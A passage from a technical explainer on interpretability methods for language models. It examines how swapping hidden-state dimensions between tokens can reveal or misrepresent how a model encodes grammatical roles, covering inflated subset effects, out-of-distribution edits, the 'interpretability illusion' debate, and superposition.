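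The random draws also help with the majority vote. Suppose that A, B and C are each switched on independently with probability p. The roles then reverse with probability 3p² − 2p³, and raising one dimension's probability increases the chance of reversal at a rate of 2p(1 − p). This rate is 0 when p is 0, which is why testing one dimension alone detects nothing. At p = 0.5 the rate is 0.5, so training can detect each dimension's effect. Once two of the dimensions are always on, the third has no effect, and the penalty switches it off.

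De Cao and colleagues trained masks for two tasks. One was changing the number of a verb, as in "The kid behind the tree avoids", and the other was changing the pronoun after sentences like "The ranger yelled because". The table shows the average number of units in the mask, out of 1,300, and how often the edit reversed the model's preference on held-out sentences.

| Task | Edit at the subject only | Edit at every word |
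|---|---|---|
| Verb number | 5.7 units, 91.5% | 2.0 units, 95.8% |
| "He" or "she" | 5.3 units, 93.9% | 3.0 units, 99.9% |

Repeating the subject-only edit on five LSTMs trained from different starting points gave similar results (4.7 units and 88.7%). With edits at every word, all ten runs of the verb task yielded the same two units, 79 and 776. Lakretz and colleagues had earlier zeroed units one at a time and found unit 776 but not unit 79. A search over combinations can therefore find units that a search over single units misses.

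These small numbers do not apply directly to dimension swaps, because the edits did not use values from another token. Most of the learned replacement values were close to −1 or 1, the limits of what an LSTM unit can hold. A swap can only use the value at the other noun, which may be less extreme, so it could need more units to get the same result. De Cao and colleagues also tried choosing 26 units by integrated gradients and setting them to zero, which reversed only 31.5% of preferences. The learned edit may have done better partly because of its replacement values, not just its choice of units.

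*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark built on facts about entities such as cities, uses a mask that is closer to a swap. The method mixes each neuron's value in the base run with its value in the source run and gradually forces the mix towards one or the other. It scored somewhat lower on the benchmark than learned subspaces did. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies a mask to directions computed from a sample of the model's vectors, so it selects a subspace rather than a set of dimensions.

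A size penalty makes the mask small but does not guarantee that every remaining unit is needed. A final pass of backward removal is therefore sensible, and it takes only a few tests on a set this small.

### Subsets with a larger effect than the whole vector

Greedy searches and trained masks choose dimensions because they have a large effect, and this can inflate the result. Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts of a hidden vector add up to the effect of the whole vector. Orthogonal parts are parts at right angles to each other, and separate dimensions are a special case. "To first order" means treating the score as a linear function of the vector. If δ is the change in the vector and w is the gradient of the score, the score changes by

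w · δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … ,

with one term for each dimension. Replacing a subset of dimensions adds up only the terms for that subset.

Suppose a vector has three dimensions with effects of 5, 3 and −2. Replacing the whole vector has an effect of 6, but replacing only the top two dimensions has an effect of 8, so the subset seems to carry 133% of the role. The subset has a larger effect only because it leaves out the dimension that has the opposite effect. That dimension may be just as much a part of how the model represents the role, so the larger effect doesn't show that the subset isolates the role more cleanly than the whole vector does.

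The same selection can make a subset look too small. If the threshold is 80% of the whole effect, or 4.8 logits, the dimension with an effect of 5 is enough by itself. The researcher could then report that one dimension accounts for 83% of the effect, even though another dimension contributes 3 logits in the same direction.

The inflation can be very large when the effects of many dimensions cancel. If 1,000 dimensions each have an effect of 0.02 logits and 1,000 others each have an effect of −0.02, replacing only the positive ones changes the score by 20 logits, even though replacing all 2,000 leaves it unchanged.

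Tanyel and Ayvaz measured inflation for directions learned with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying the part of the state along it from a source input produces the source's answer. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. With the usual cross-entropy loss, copying along the learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was 1.6 to 3 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to train the direction to match the whole state's effect, the median distance from that effect fell to 3%.

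Inside the network, the gap can be much wider. In one small model reading a film review, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of changing the input, while copying just the learned direction there had 86%.

Testing on new sentences removes apparent effects that come from chance, but it does not reveal this kind of inflation, because the excess is a real and repeatable effect of the edit. On new prompts from *RAVEL*, the learned direction still had a larger effect than the whole state in 223 of the 224 cases where there was clear room for an excess.

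The first-order sum also covers chosen subsets of dimensions, which suggests that they are inflated in the same way, but Tanyel and Ayvaz did not measure them. Subsets also have less room for inflation than learned directions, because replacing a dimension can only give it its value from the source, whereas copying along a learned direction can also change dimensions that have the same value in both inputs.

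The angle between the average change in the vector and the direction that the output depends on gives a rough estimate of the inflation. At the last state before the output, the median angle was 79.7°, at which the best learned direction would have 3.3 times the effect of the whole vector. If the entries of both vectors were normally distributed, selecting every dimension that contributes positively to the effect would give about 2.3 times the whole vector's effect. That selection would include more than half of all dimensions, so the effect of a small subset would be inflated less in absolute terms.

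How the dimensions are chosen should matter too. In the DAS experiments, directions computed from the difference between class means had effects that stayed close to the whole-state effect, because that method doesn't select for a large effect. By analogy, ranking dimensions by class means and measuring their effect afterwards should inflate the effect less than a greedy search or a trained mask.

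Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check that needs at most five runs of the model per test pair:

1. Copy the whole state at the same site and measure the effect. Do this alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and use the larger of the two effects that the site contributes.
2. Divide the effect of the chosen part by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the way the part was chosen.
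3. If the chosen part has an effect but the whole state has none, do not treat the result as evidence that the model uses that site. The edit may have activated a pathway that is dormant on real text.

They also recommend repeating the edit with attention weights held fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention. In the example with three dimensions, the top two have a ratio of 8/6, or 1.33. A ratio below 1 does not rule out selection, since the single dimension with an effect of 5 has a ratio of 0.83.

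For roles, the whole-state reference has to come from the mirrored sentence. A subset that exchanges only the roles will always legitimately outperform a whole-vector swap within the sentence, because the whole-vector swap also exchanges the words. The first-order sum fails in that case and also for the majority vote, where swapping three dimensions together produces a complete reversal even though each has no effect on its own.

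### What to report about a minimal subset

A minimal subset is meaningful only with its threshold. In the simulated fly, Mahdavi and colleagues found a single smallest circuit when they allowed the walking score to drop by 0.05, and alternatives of 148 or 149 neurons when they allowed 0.10. They also limit how many runs may fail, since a good average can hide a few complete failures. The equivalent for a dimension swap is to report both the average effect and the share of sentences in which the answer reverses. The search method and the number of tests belong in the report too, because a short search may have missed a smaller subset.

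The effect of the swap should be measured on sentences that were not used in the ranking or the search. Testing more sentences gives a tighter bound on the failure rate. If the swap works in 32 out of 32 new sentences, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. If it works in 300 out of 300, the upper limit drops to 1%.

Two comparisons show whether the particular dimensions matter. One swaps random subsets of the same size, and the other swaps the complement, meaning every dimension outside the subset. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, made both comparisons for a learned subspace. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and asked it to continue the pattern. Shuffling the answers in the examples lowered its accuracy from 66.0% to 40.0%. The researchers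 then copied parts of the state at layer 30 from the unshuffled run:

| Part copied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| Whole vector | 65.5% |
| Learned subspace of 73 directions | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 directions | 40.0% |

The 73 directions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, and their complement recovered none. In a related test of whether the model could be made to follow a different relation, copying the learned subspace succeeded in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 2.5% with no edit. Each of the 73 directions can mix all 4,096 dimensions, so they are not a minimal subset of dimensions, but the same comparisons would also work for such a subset.

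If swapping the complement also reverses the roles, the chosen subset is sufficient, but the model has another copy of the role information elsewhere. In a swap within one sentence, however, the complement of a role subset includes the dimensions that carry the words, so swapping it could reverse the answer without changing the roles. The values should therefore come from the mirrored sentence here too. If swapping the complement has no effect, the result is harder to interpret.

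Finally, the researcher should report how much the subset changes when they repeat the search with other sentences, other nouns or another random start. For verb number, De Cao and colleagues found four units in all ten runs and a fifth unit in eight. Four more units each appeared in at most four runs. So the subset has a stable core, and its remaining units are partly interchangeable.

Runs can have low overlap even when the search succeeds. In the majority vote, different runs would return different pairs of dimensions, and every pair would reverse the roles even though no dimension is common to all three. To distinguish this from noise, the researcher can test each run's subset on the other runs' sentences, then try new combinations of dimensions drawn from different runs. If one run found A and B, another found B and C, and both pairs reverse the roles on the other runs' sentences, swapping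 A and C should work too.

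## When the edited vector is one the model never produces

A dimension swap uses only values that the model computed at one of the two tokens. The edited vector may still be one that the model never computes on real text, because values in different dimensions are normally correlated. This difference between edited and real vectors is called a distribution shift. If later layers react to the unusual combination itself, a swap can reverse the model's answer without showing much about how the model finds the agent in an ordinary sentence.

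### Real values in combinations that never occur

Suppose dimensions 5 and 6 are both 2 at every agent and both −2 at every patient. Swapping only dimension 5 leaves the agent with (−2, 2) and the patient with (2, −2). The model never processed either pair during training, so training has not shaped how its later layers respond to them.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this problem is hard to avoid. In their simplest case, the real vectors fill a disc of radius r, which includes (r, 0) at its right edge and (0, r) at its top. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc.

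Swapping single coordinates between vectors in a set can never produce a vector outside it only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. Any such combination can be built by starting with one vector in the set and copying in the other values one at a time from vectors that have them. If no copy leaves the set, the final combination must belong to it too. A set without gaps or dents must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Many dimensions of a real model's vectors are correlated, so the vectors are very unlikely to form such a box. Some swaps therefore very likely leave the set, though any particular swap may stay within the normal range.

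Grant and colleagues also repeated Feng and Steinhardt's opposite shifts at two positions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compared the edited vectors with the ones the model computes when the pairs really are in the other order. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the vectors in one set must move to match the other set. The edited vectors were further from the real ones than two sets of real vectors were from each other. So even the published method most similar to a dimension swap produces unusual vectors, although this does not make the conclusions drawn from it wrong.

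### Effects on length, attention and later layers

Most current models divide a token's vector by its root mean square, a measure of its length, before each attention or feed-forward block. Changing one dimension can therefore change the values the block receives for all the others. This effect is small for most dimensions. In a vector of 4,096 dimensions with typical values around 1, replacing a 3 with a 0 changes the root mean square by about 0.1%.

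However, trained transformers usually have a few dimensions with far larger values than the rest. Suppose one of them is 100 at "nurse" and 20 at "pilot", while all other values have a size of 1. Swapping it cuts the root mean square at "nurse" from 1.86 to 1.05. The next block receives the other 4,095 values at "nurse" as 77% larger than before, and those at "pilot" as 44% smaller. If the answer changes, the cause may be this rescaling and not anything the dimension encodes about roles.

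*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* treats normalisation as nearly linear because the scaling factors of real examples differ little in a trained model. This approximation is reasonable for real vectors, but not for an edit to a dimension with very large values. A researcher can check whether this affects the result by repeating the swap with the scaling factors held at their original values. It is also sensible to avoid placing either noun at the very start of the text, where the largest values often occur.

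A swap can also change attention weights. If an edited token gets more attention, later tokens read more of everything at that position, including the dimensions the researcher left alone. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that when learned directions inside the network had more effect than the whole vector, most of the excess came through changed attention weights. For a relational property, though, the model may use the information by changing attention, so an effect through attention is no reason to dismiss a swap.

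Later layers can also hide an effect by compensating for the edit. If a swap would lower the logit difference by 12 but later attention heads restore 9 of that, the researcher measures a fall of only 3. As Makelov and colleagues point out, McGrath and others found in 2023 that some components stay inactive until an earlier one fails and then perform its function, which makes the earlier component look unimportant. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a dimension doesn't carry the property. A researcher can look for compensation by recording each later component's contribution to the logit difference before and after the swap, and checking whether some contributions move in the opposite direction to the rest.

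### The dormant-pathway illusion

Compensation can hide a real mechanism, but an edit can also create an apparent mechanism that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of three hidden neurons. The input x reaches the neurons with weights (1, 0, 1), so their values are (x, 0, x). The output adds them up with weights (0, 2, 1):

y = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

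Neuron 1 is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Neuron 3 carries the signal. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and copies in parts of its state from a run on the input 5.

| Part copied | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
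| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| An equal mix of neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying along the equal mix sets the sum of neurons 1 and 2 to its value in the other run, 5, and leaves their difference at 1, so their values become 3 and 2. The dormant neuron now has a value that no input could give it, and the output changes to 5, as if the researcher had copied neuron 3. This happens because the disconnected neuron varies with the input and the dormant neuron affects the output.

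Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using sentences like those with "Mary" and "John". They used DAS to train one direction among the neurons of the layer-8 feed-forward block and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token. Each was meant to encode which name comes first. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward block contributes little to this task. Its 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions are disconnected. In the residual stream, where no direction is disconnected from everything, they counted a direction as disconnected if the three main heads that copy the answer don't read it.

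| Part copied | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

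In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Copying all the neurons together even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part made little difference. The researchers also tested a block with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about names, and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. They conclude that such directions probably exist in any feed-forward block between two components that exchange the relevant information, whether or not the block takes part in the exchange.

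### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept much of the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They first apply the same test to neuron 3, which supposedly carries the signal. The output depends on the hidden values only through the combination (0, 2, 1), and the part of neuron 3's direction that lies along this combination is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along that part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so by this test neuron 3 would be an illusion too.

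That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. At the same shortened length, the supposedly illusory mix keeps 40% of its effect, more than neuron 3 does. If the researcher rescales both parts to length 1, both keep their full effect, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So the test cannot pick out neuron 3 in this example, with or without rescaling. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where the block can write in 768 independent directions and the test did separate the two learned directions.

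Their broader argument is geometric. Real inputs produce only some of the possible hidden vectors. In the small network, these vectors lie along a single line, and nothing requires that line to be at right angles to the disconnected directions. Ordinary interchange interventions on neurons therefore have the same property, and a large disconnected part is no sign of a fault. Wu and colleagues also show that, with different axes, the same network computes

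y = x − x + x.

On this description, it copies the input three times and two of the copies cancel out. The learned mix is then one of the copies. Both descriptions give the same output for every input, so we cannot choose between them from behaviour alone.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the experimental evidence. They interpret an edit that flips 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, as a failure to find any relevant structure. When they repeated the experiment, the residual stream direction succeeded in 70% of cases and the feed-forward direction in 4%. They also object to scoring by logit difference, because an edit that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues also reported illusory directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but trained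 each one on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction shows only that an edit can make the model return the other answer.

The last objection is convincing for the factual experiments. The one about flipped answers is weaker, because several components often share a signal in GPT-2, and three that each removed 46.7% of the logit difference would together reverse the answer. The result with random weights is also hard to interpret as a discovery about what the model learned. But the reply shows that whether "the model does not use this direction" is true depends on which units count as the model's parts. Makelov and colleagues accept this for their small network. For GPT-2, they argue that attention heads and feed-forward blocks are natural units, and that strong signals which almost exactly cancel are probably uncommon.

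### Whether single dimensions are open to the illusion

In the three-neuron network, swapping whole neurons never produces the illusion. Neuron 1 changes but doesn't affect the output, and neuron 2 has the same value in both runs, so swapping it does nothing. More generally, for small changes, the effect of swapping a dimension is its change in value times its gradient, so the same dimension must both change and have a nonzero gradient. The illusion combines a change in one dimension with the gradient of another, which requires a direction that mixes the two.

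This protection depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues rotate the axes of their network so that the equal mix of neurons 1 and 2 becomes a single neuron. The hidden values are then (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The network still computes the same function, but copying the first neuron now changes the output from 1 to 5. The old neuron 3 is now a mix of a disconnected neuron and a dormant one.

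There is good reason to treat MLP neurons as natural axes, because each passes through the nonlinear function separately and a rotation would change the computation. The case is much weaker for dimensions of the residual stream, because layers read and write them through matrices that could absorb most rotations. A single dimension there may therefore already be the kind of mix that causes the problem.

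An example by Grant and colleagues shows how this could mislead a dimension swap. A model's answer depends on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄.

On real text, h₁ and h₂ are always equal and cancel out, so the other two dimensions decide the answer. Take two real vectors, one for each answer, and exchange some of their values:

| Dimensions exchanged | First vector | y | Second vector | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
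| None | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 |
| 2 | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 | (3, 1, −1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (3, 3, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 | (3, 3, 1, 1) | 1 |

Swapping dimension 2 exchanges the two answers perfectly, although it leaves the deciding dimensions unchanged. Its effect is exactly as large as that of swapping the whole vectors, so comparing the two would not reveal a problem. But swapping dimension 1 has an equal and opposite effect, which does suggest one. After finding a strong dimension, a researcher should therefore swap it together with the dimensions whose swaps have the largest opposite effects. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though it could arise when the inputs to a layer vary in only a few directions. Partial cancellation seems more plausible and would mislead in the same way,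 but less.

Searching for the most effective edit makes such accidents more likely. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so they don't change the model's normal behaviour, but an edit can activate them by pushing a later layer outside its usual range. Switching the pathways off shows which edits depended on them.

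When the added pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range and the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81 to 100% of the successful edits that DAS found got most of their effect from those pathways. On subject-verb agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Searching over sets of dimensions carries a similar risk, though with fewer options than DAS. Swapping a dimension the researcher chose in advance is safer.

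### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unusual vector is not always a problem. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that the researcher's claim is about. For example, an edit may change the vector only in directions that later layers ignore. Later layers may also use only the sign of a dimension, so that a value of 7 has the same effect as a value of 3, even if the model never produces a 7 alongside the vector's other values.

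They call a divergence pernicious if it undermines the claim, and describe two ways this can happen. One is that an edit can activate a hidden pathway, which never operates on real text but gives the expected answer. In one of their examples, three units feed into a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is inactive for every real vector of either class. Adding the difference between the class averages to one class B vector raises the score from 0 to 0.5, as intended, but the increase comes entirely from the third unit. When they move the edited vector back to the nearest mixture of real class A vectors, the third unit becomes inactive and the score is no longer positive.

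An edit can also cause a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the tested sentences but alters behaviour in others. In an extension of the same example, the edited vector gives class A as expected until another part of the network adds a moderate signal for class C. That signal would normally be too weak to change the output, but the edit has already moved the network partway towards class C. Similarly, a role swap could pass a test on "who did the thanking?" and then cause an unrelated error in a longer text. Testing the swap in varied contexts helps, but no researcher can test every context.

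Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway is acceptable if the claim is only that changing certain dimensions can control the model's answer, but not if the claim is that the model normally uses those dimensions to find the agent.

Grant and colleagues train interventions to keep edited vectors close to real ones. Suppose an edit should produce a vector for "nurse" as the patient of a verb. The researcher averages real vectors that have those properties, then penalises the edited vector for being far from that average and for pointing in a different direction. Grant and colleagues added this penalty to DAS on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. With a small weight on the penalty, the edits stayed closer to the real vectors and succeeded about as often as without it.

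In a small artificial task, training with a version of the penalty limited to the relevant directions reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. It also produced edits that worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and an edited vector close to real ones may still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also requires trainable parameters. A plain dimension swap has none because its values are already fixed, so the average of real vectors can serve only as a standard for comparison. A trained mask could include the penalty.

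### Checks on a dimension swap

One check is to exchange the same dimensions between two tokens with the same role. For example, the values for "baker" in "The baker thanked the clerk" can replace those for "nurse" in "The nurse thanked the pilot". The answer should still be that the nurse did the thanking. If it changes, something other than role is responsible, such as information about the words or the disruption of mixing two vectors. An unchanged answer is less informative when the two agents have nearly equal values in those dimensions, because the exchange hardly changes the vector. The check is most useful for larger subsets, which may contain dimensions unrelated to the role.

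The control that swaps random dimensions should move each vector as far as the real edit does and change its length by the same amount, since two edits can move a vector equally far while only one lengthens it. This rules out general damage and rescaling as explanations for the real edit's effect, but not a hidden pathway that responds specifically to the chosen dimensions.

Another possible measure, the distance from the edited vector to the nearest real ones, is almost insensitive to a change in a single dimension. If the nearest real vector is 60 units away and the swap moves the vector 3 units at right angles to that gap, the distance grows only to 60.07.

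Liu and Chen also found that such distances did not reliably identify the successful edits that relied on an added pathway. They scored each measure by how often it ranked such an edit as more suspicious than a genuine success, where guessing gives 0.5. The distance to the nearest real vector scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, and never above 0.62 on either task. The misleading edits were often closer to real vectors than the genuine ones, probably because an added pathway lets a small edit change the answer. A short distance is therefore no evidence that an edit works through the model's normal mechanism.

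Their own test uses later layers instead. They repeat the edited run while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has on real prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the added pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activity back towards real examples before limiting each neuron helped in most of these cases, but the test still did no better than guessing on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

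In the original models, which had no added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits of the usual kinds depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is only partly reassuring, because the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of the misleading edits whose pathways kept every neuron in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss a hidden pathway through attention, which matters for relational properties.

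Swapping the two nouns' whole vectors avoids unusual combinations within each vector, because the model computed both. If swapping only the selected dimensions has an effect but swapping the whole vectors does not, this suggests that the effect comes from an unusual combination, provided that the test question distinguishes words from roles.

Even this swap can be unnatural, because each vector sits at the wrong position. It may carry information about its old place in the sentence, and the surrounding tokens have already taken in information from the original arrangement. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a similar mismatch in Pythia-410m. They replaced the whole vectors at the adjective and verb of film reviews with those from a review of the opposite sentiment. At two layers, this edit had about 120% of the effect of changing the entire review. None of the other six models they tested showed an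 effect above 100%.

The closest comparison is to copy the same dimensions from a real counterfactual, the mirrored sentence, and check whether this changes the answer as much as the swap did. If only the swap reverses the answer, the reversal probably depends on the pilot's values being in the nurse's vector, not on the role. If both change it equally, that explanation is ruled out, but this test would not expose the cancelling pair above, because copying dimension 2 from a real counterfactual gives the same misleading result. To catch such cases, the researcher also has to compare the later layers with those in the model's normal run on the mirrored sentence. If the swap works through the usual mechanism, it should change the same later heads and neurons in the same direction, not just the final answer.

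## When features share dimensions

A dimension swap can also mislead when the edited vector looks ordinary. One dimension may hold parts of several features, such as "agent", "plural" and "person", so swapping it exchanges part of each. If the answer changes, the researcher can't tell from that alone which feature caused the change.

### How a model stores more features than it has dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of sharing in networks small enough to draw on paper. They treat a feature as a property of the input that the model represents by a direction. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the hidden vector extends along that direction. Only two directions can be at right angles in two dimensions, but a network can represent a third feature if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap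 causes interference, meaning that a feature that is present also changes the apparent strength of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

In their main experiment, a network had to squeeze a long list of feature values, x, into a short vector, h, and then recover the list:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a list of fitted constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers drew the feature values at random and varied how often each feature was absent.

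With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how rare the features were. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

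Rarity helps because two features interfere only when at least one is present, and rare features seldom occur together. The ReLU helps because it removes negative interference. If one feature pushes the reading of an absent feature below zero, the output is still zero. Language has a huge number of potentially useful features, most of them absent from any given token, so a language model can similarly represent more of them by letting them overlap. It also has far more dimensions than the small networks. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of their small networks' behaviour carries over to real ones.

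The small networks also tended to put features that always co-occur at right angles to each other, and features that never co-occur in opposite directions. A noun is seldom both agent and patient of the same verb, so a language model might store these roles as opposite ends of one direction. If that direction ran along a single dimension, swapping that dimension between two tokens could exchange the roles stored for them.

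### A swap with three features in two dimensions

When three equally important and equally rare features share two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

feature 1 = (1, 0)
feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose feature 1 means "person", feature 2 means "agent" and feature 3 means "plural". In "The nurse thanked the pilot", the nurse has features 1 and 2, so its vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). The pilot has only feature 1, so its vector is (1, 0). A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the vector by the feature's direction, dimension by dimension, and adding the results. The table gives the reading at the nurse minus the reading at the pilot.

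| Feature | No edit | Swap dimension 1 | Swap dimension 2 | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, person | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, agent | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3, plural | −0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Both nouns are people, but their readings for "person" differ by 0.5 because the agent feature interferes at the nurse.

Swapping dimension 2 moves the agent reading from 1.0 to −0.5, which is three quarters of the change from the whole swap. Dimension 1 accounts for the other quarter, but swapping it alone lowers the reading only to 0.5, so the nurse still looks like the agent. A researcher who looks only for a reversal would get a false negative, concluding that dimension 1 has nothing to do with the role.

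The last row contains a false positive. Both nouns are singular, yet swapping dimension 2 moves the plural reading from −0.5 to 1.0, further than swapping the whole vectors does. If a later layer compares the two nouns on this reading, the swap will reverse the result. The researcher could then wrongly report that dimension 2 carries a difference in number between them. Even in the test for agents, it would be wrong to call dimension 2 the agent dimension, because the plural feature depends on it just as heavily.

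A nonlinear function can hide some of this interference. After dimension 2 is swapped, the plural reading is −0.25 at the nurse and −1.25 at the pilot. A ReLU would set both to zero, removing the false positive, but the agent reading would still reverse. Attention compares the raw scores of different tokens at this stage, without such a filter. Interference is therefore a particular concern for relations, which a model may resolve by choosing which token to attend to.

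Similar mistakes can occur without superposition. For example, suppose two features lie at right angles, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and two nouns differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. Swapping dimension 1 removes the difference in the first feature and creates a difference of −1 in the second, because neither feature lines up with a dimension. Superposition makes some misalignment unavoidable, since there are more features than dimensions and each feature cannot have its own.

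In a full-sized vector, false negatives are likely to be the bigger problem. If two nouns differ only in a feature with direction w, of length 1, then swapping a set C of dimensions multiplies the difference in that feature's reading by

1 − 2 Σ w_d², summed over the dimensions d in C.

The swap reverses the difference only if the chosen dimensions account for more than half of the sum of squares. If w is a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, one dimension typically accounts for 1/4,096 of the sum, so swapping it changes the reading by about 0.05%. Even if the researcher picks the largest entries first, cancelling the difference takes about 500 dimensions, and reaching 80% of the effect of a whole swap takes about 1,300. These figures assume normally distributed entries and a linear reading. Researchers searching for subsets can compare their results with them. If ten dimensions carry 80%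 of a role, for example, the role's direction is much closer to the axes than a random direction would be.

### Whether the dimensions are special

Elhage and colleagues say that a vector has a privileged basis if something in the architecture makes its individual dimensions special. By this definition, the residual stream has none, because we can rotate it and adjust the matrices that write to it and read from it to compensate. The rotated model gives the same output for every text, but each dimension of its residual stream is a mixture of the old ones. The claim "Dimension 1,203 marks the subject" could therefore be true of the original model and false of the rotated one.

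Training can still favour some axes over others. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, which scales the step for each parameter separately. If the gradient for two parameters is (1, 0.1), Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the whole gradient lies along one of them, the first step follows the gradient. The path of training therefore depends on the axes, even though the finished model could be rotated without changing its output.

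The few dimensions with very large values in trained models are a sign of this. A random rotation would spread a single value of 100 over all 4,096 dimensions at about 1.6 each, so such outliers would be very unlikely in a model whose axes were no different from other directions. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, also matters. BERT and GPT-2 both used it on values that feed the residual stream. It discourages a model from relying on any single dimension, so it probably makes a property less likely to be stored in one dimension, as a dimension swap requires. We can't tell from either effect whether a grammatical role lines up with a dimension.

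MLP neurons are a better-founded unit because they apply a nonlinear function, so rotating their inputs changes the computation. For example, applying a ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

Researchers can swap MLP neurons between tokens too. If neuron n has the values a(i) and a(j) at two tokens, and writes to the residual stream along the direction u, exchanging its values adds

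(a(j) − a(i)) × u

to the stream at token i and subtracts the same vector at token j. This is an opposite shift at two positions, like the one Feng and Steinhardt used, along a direction that the model itself learned. But it exchanges only what this neuron adds at this layer. Anything that attention or earlier layers have already written to the two tokens stays in place, which could include most of the information about who did what to whom.

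A privileged basis also makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues observe that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as superposition would predict.

### Dimensions compared with subspaces and sparse features

If features mostly don't align with individual dimensions, edits along learned directions should change one property with fewer side effects than edits to a set of dimensions. *RAVEL* tests this on facts about entities. It copies part of the hidden vector at "Tokyo" into a prompt about Paris. If that part encodes only the continent, Llama2-7B should place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. The benchmark scores how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

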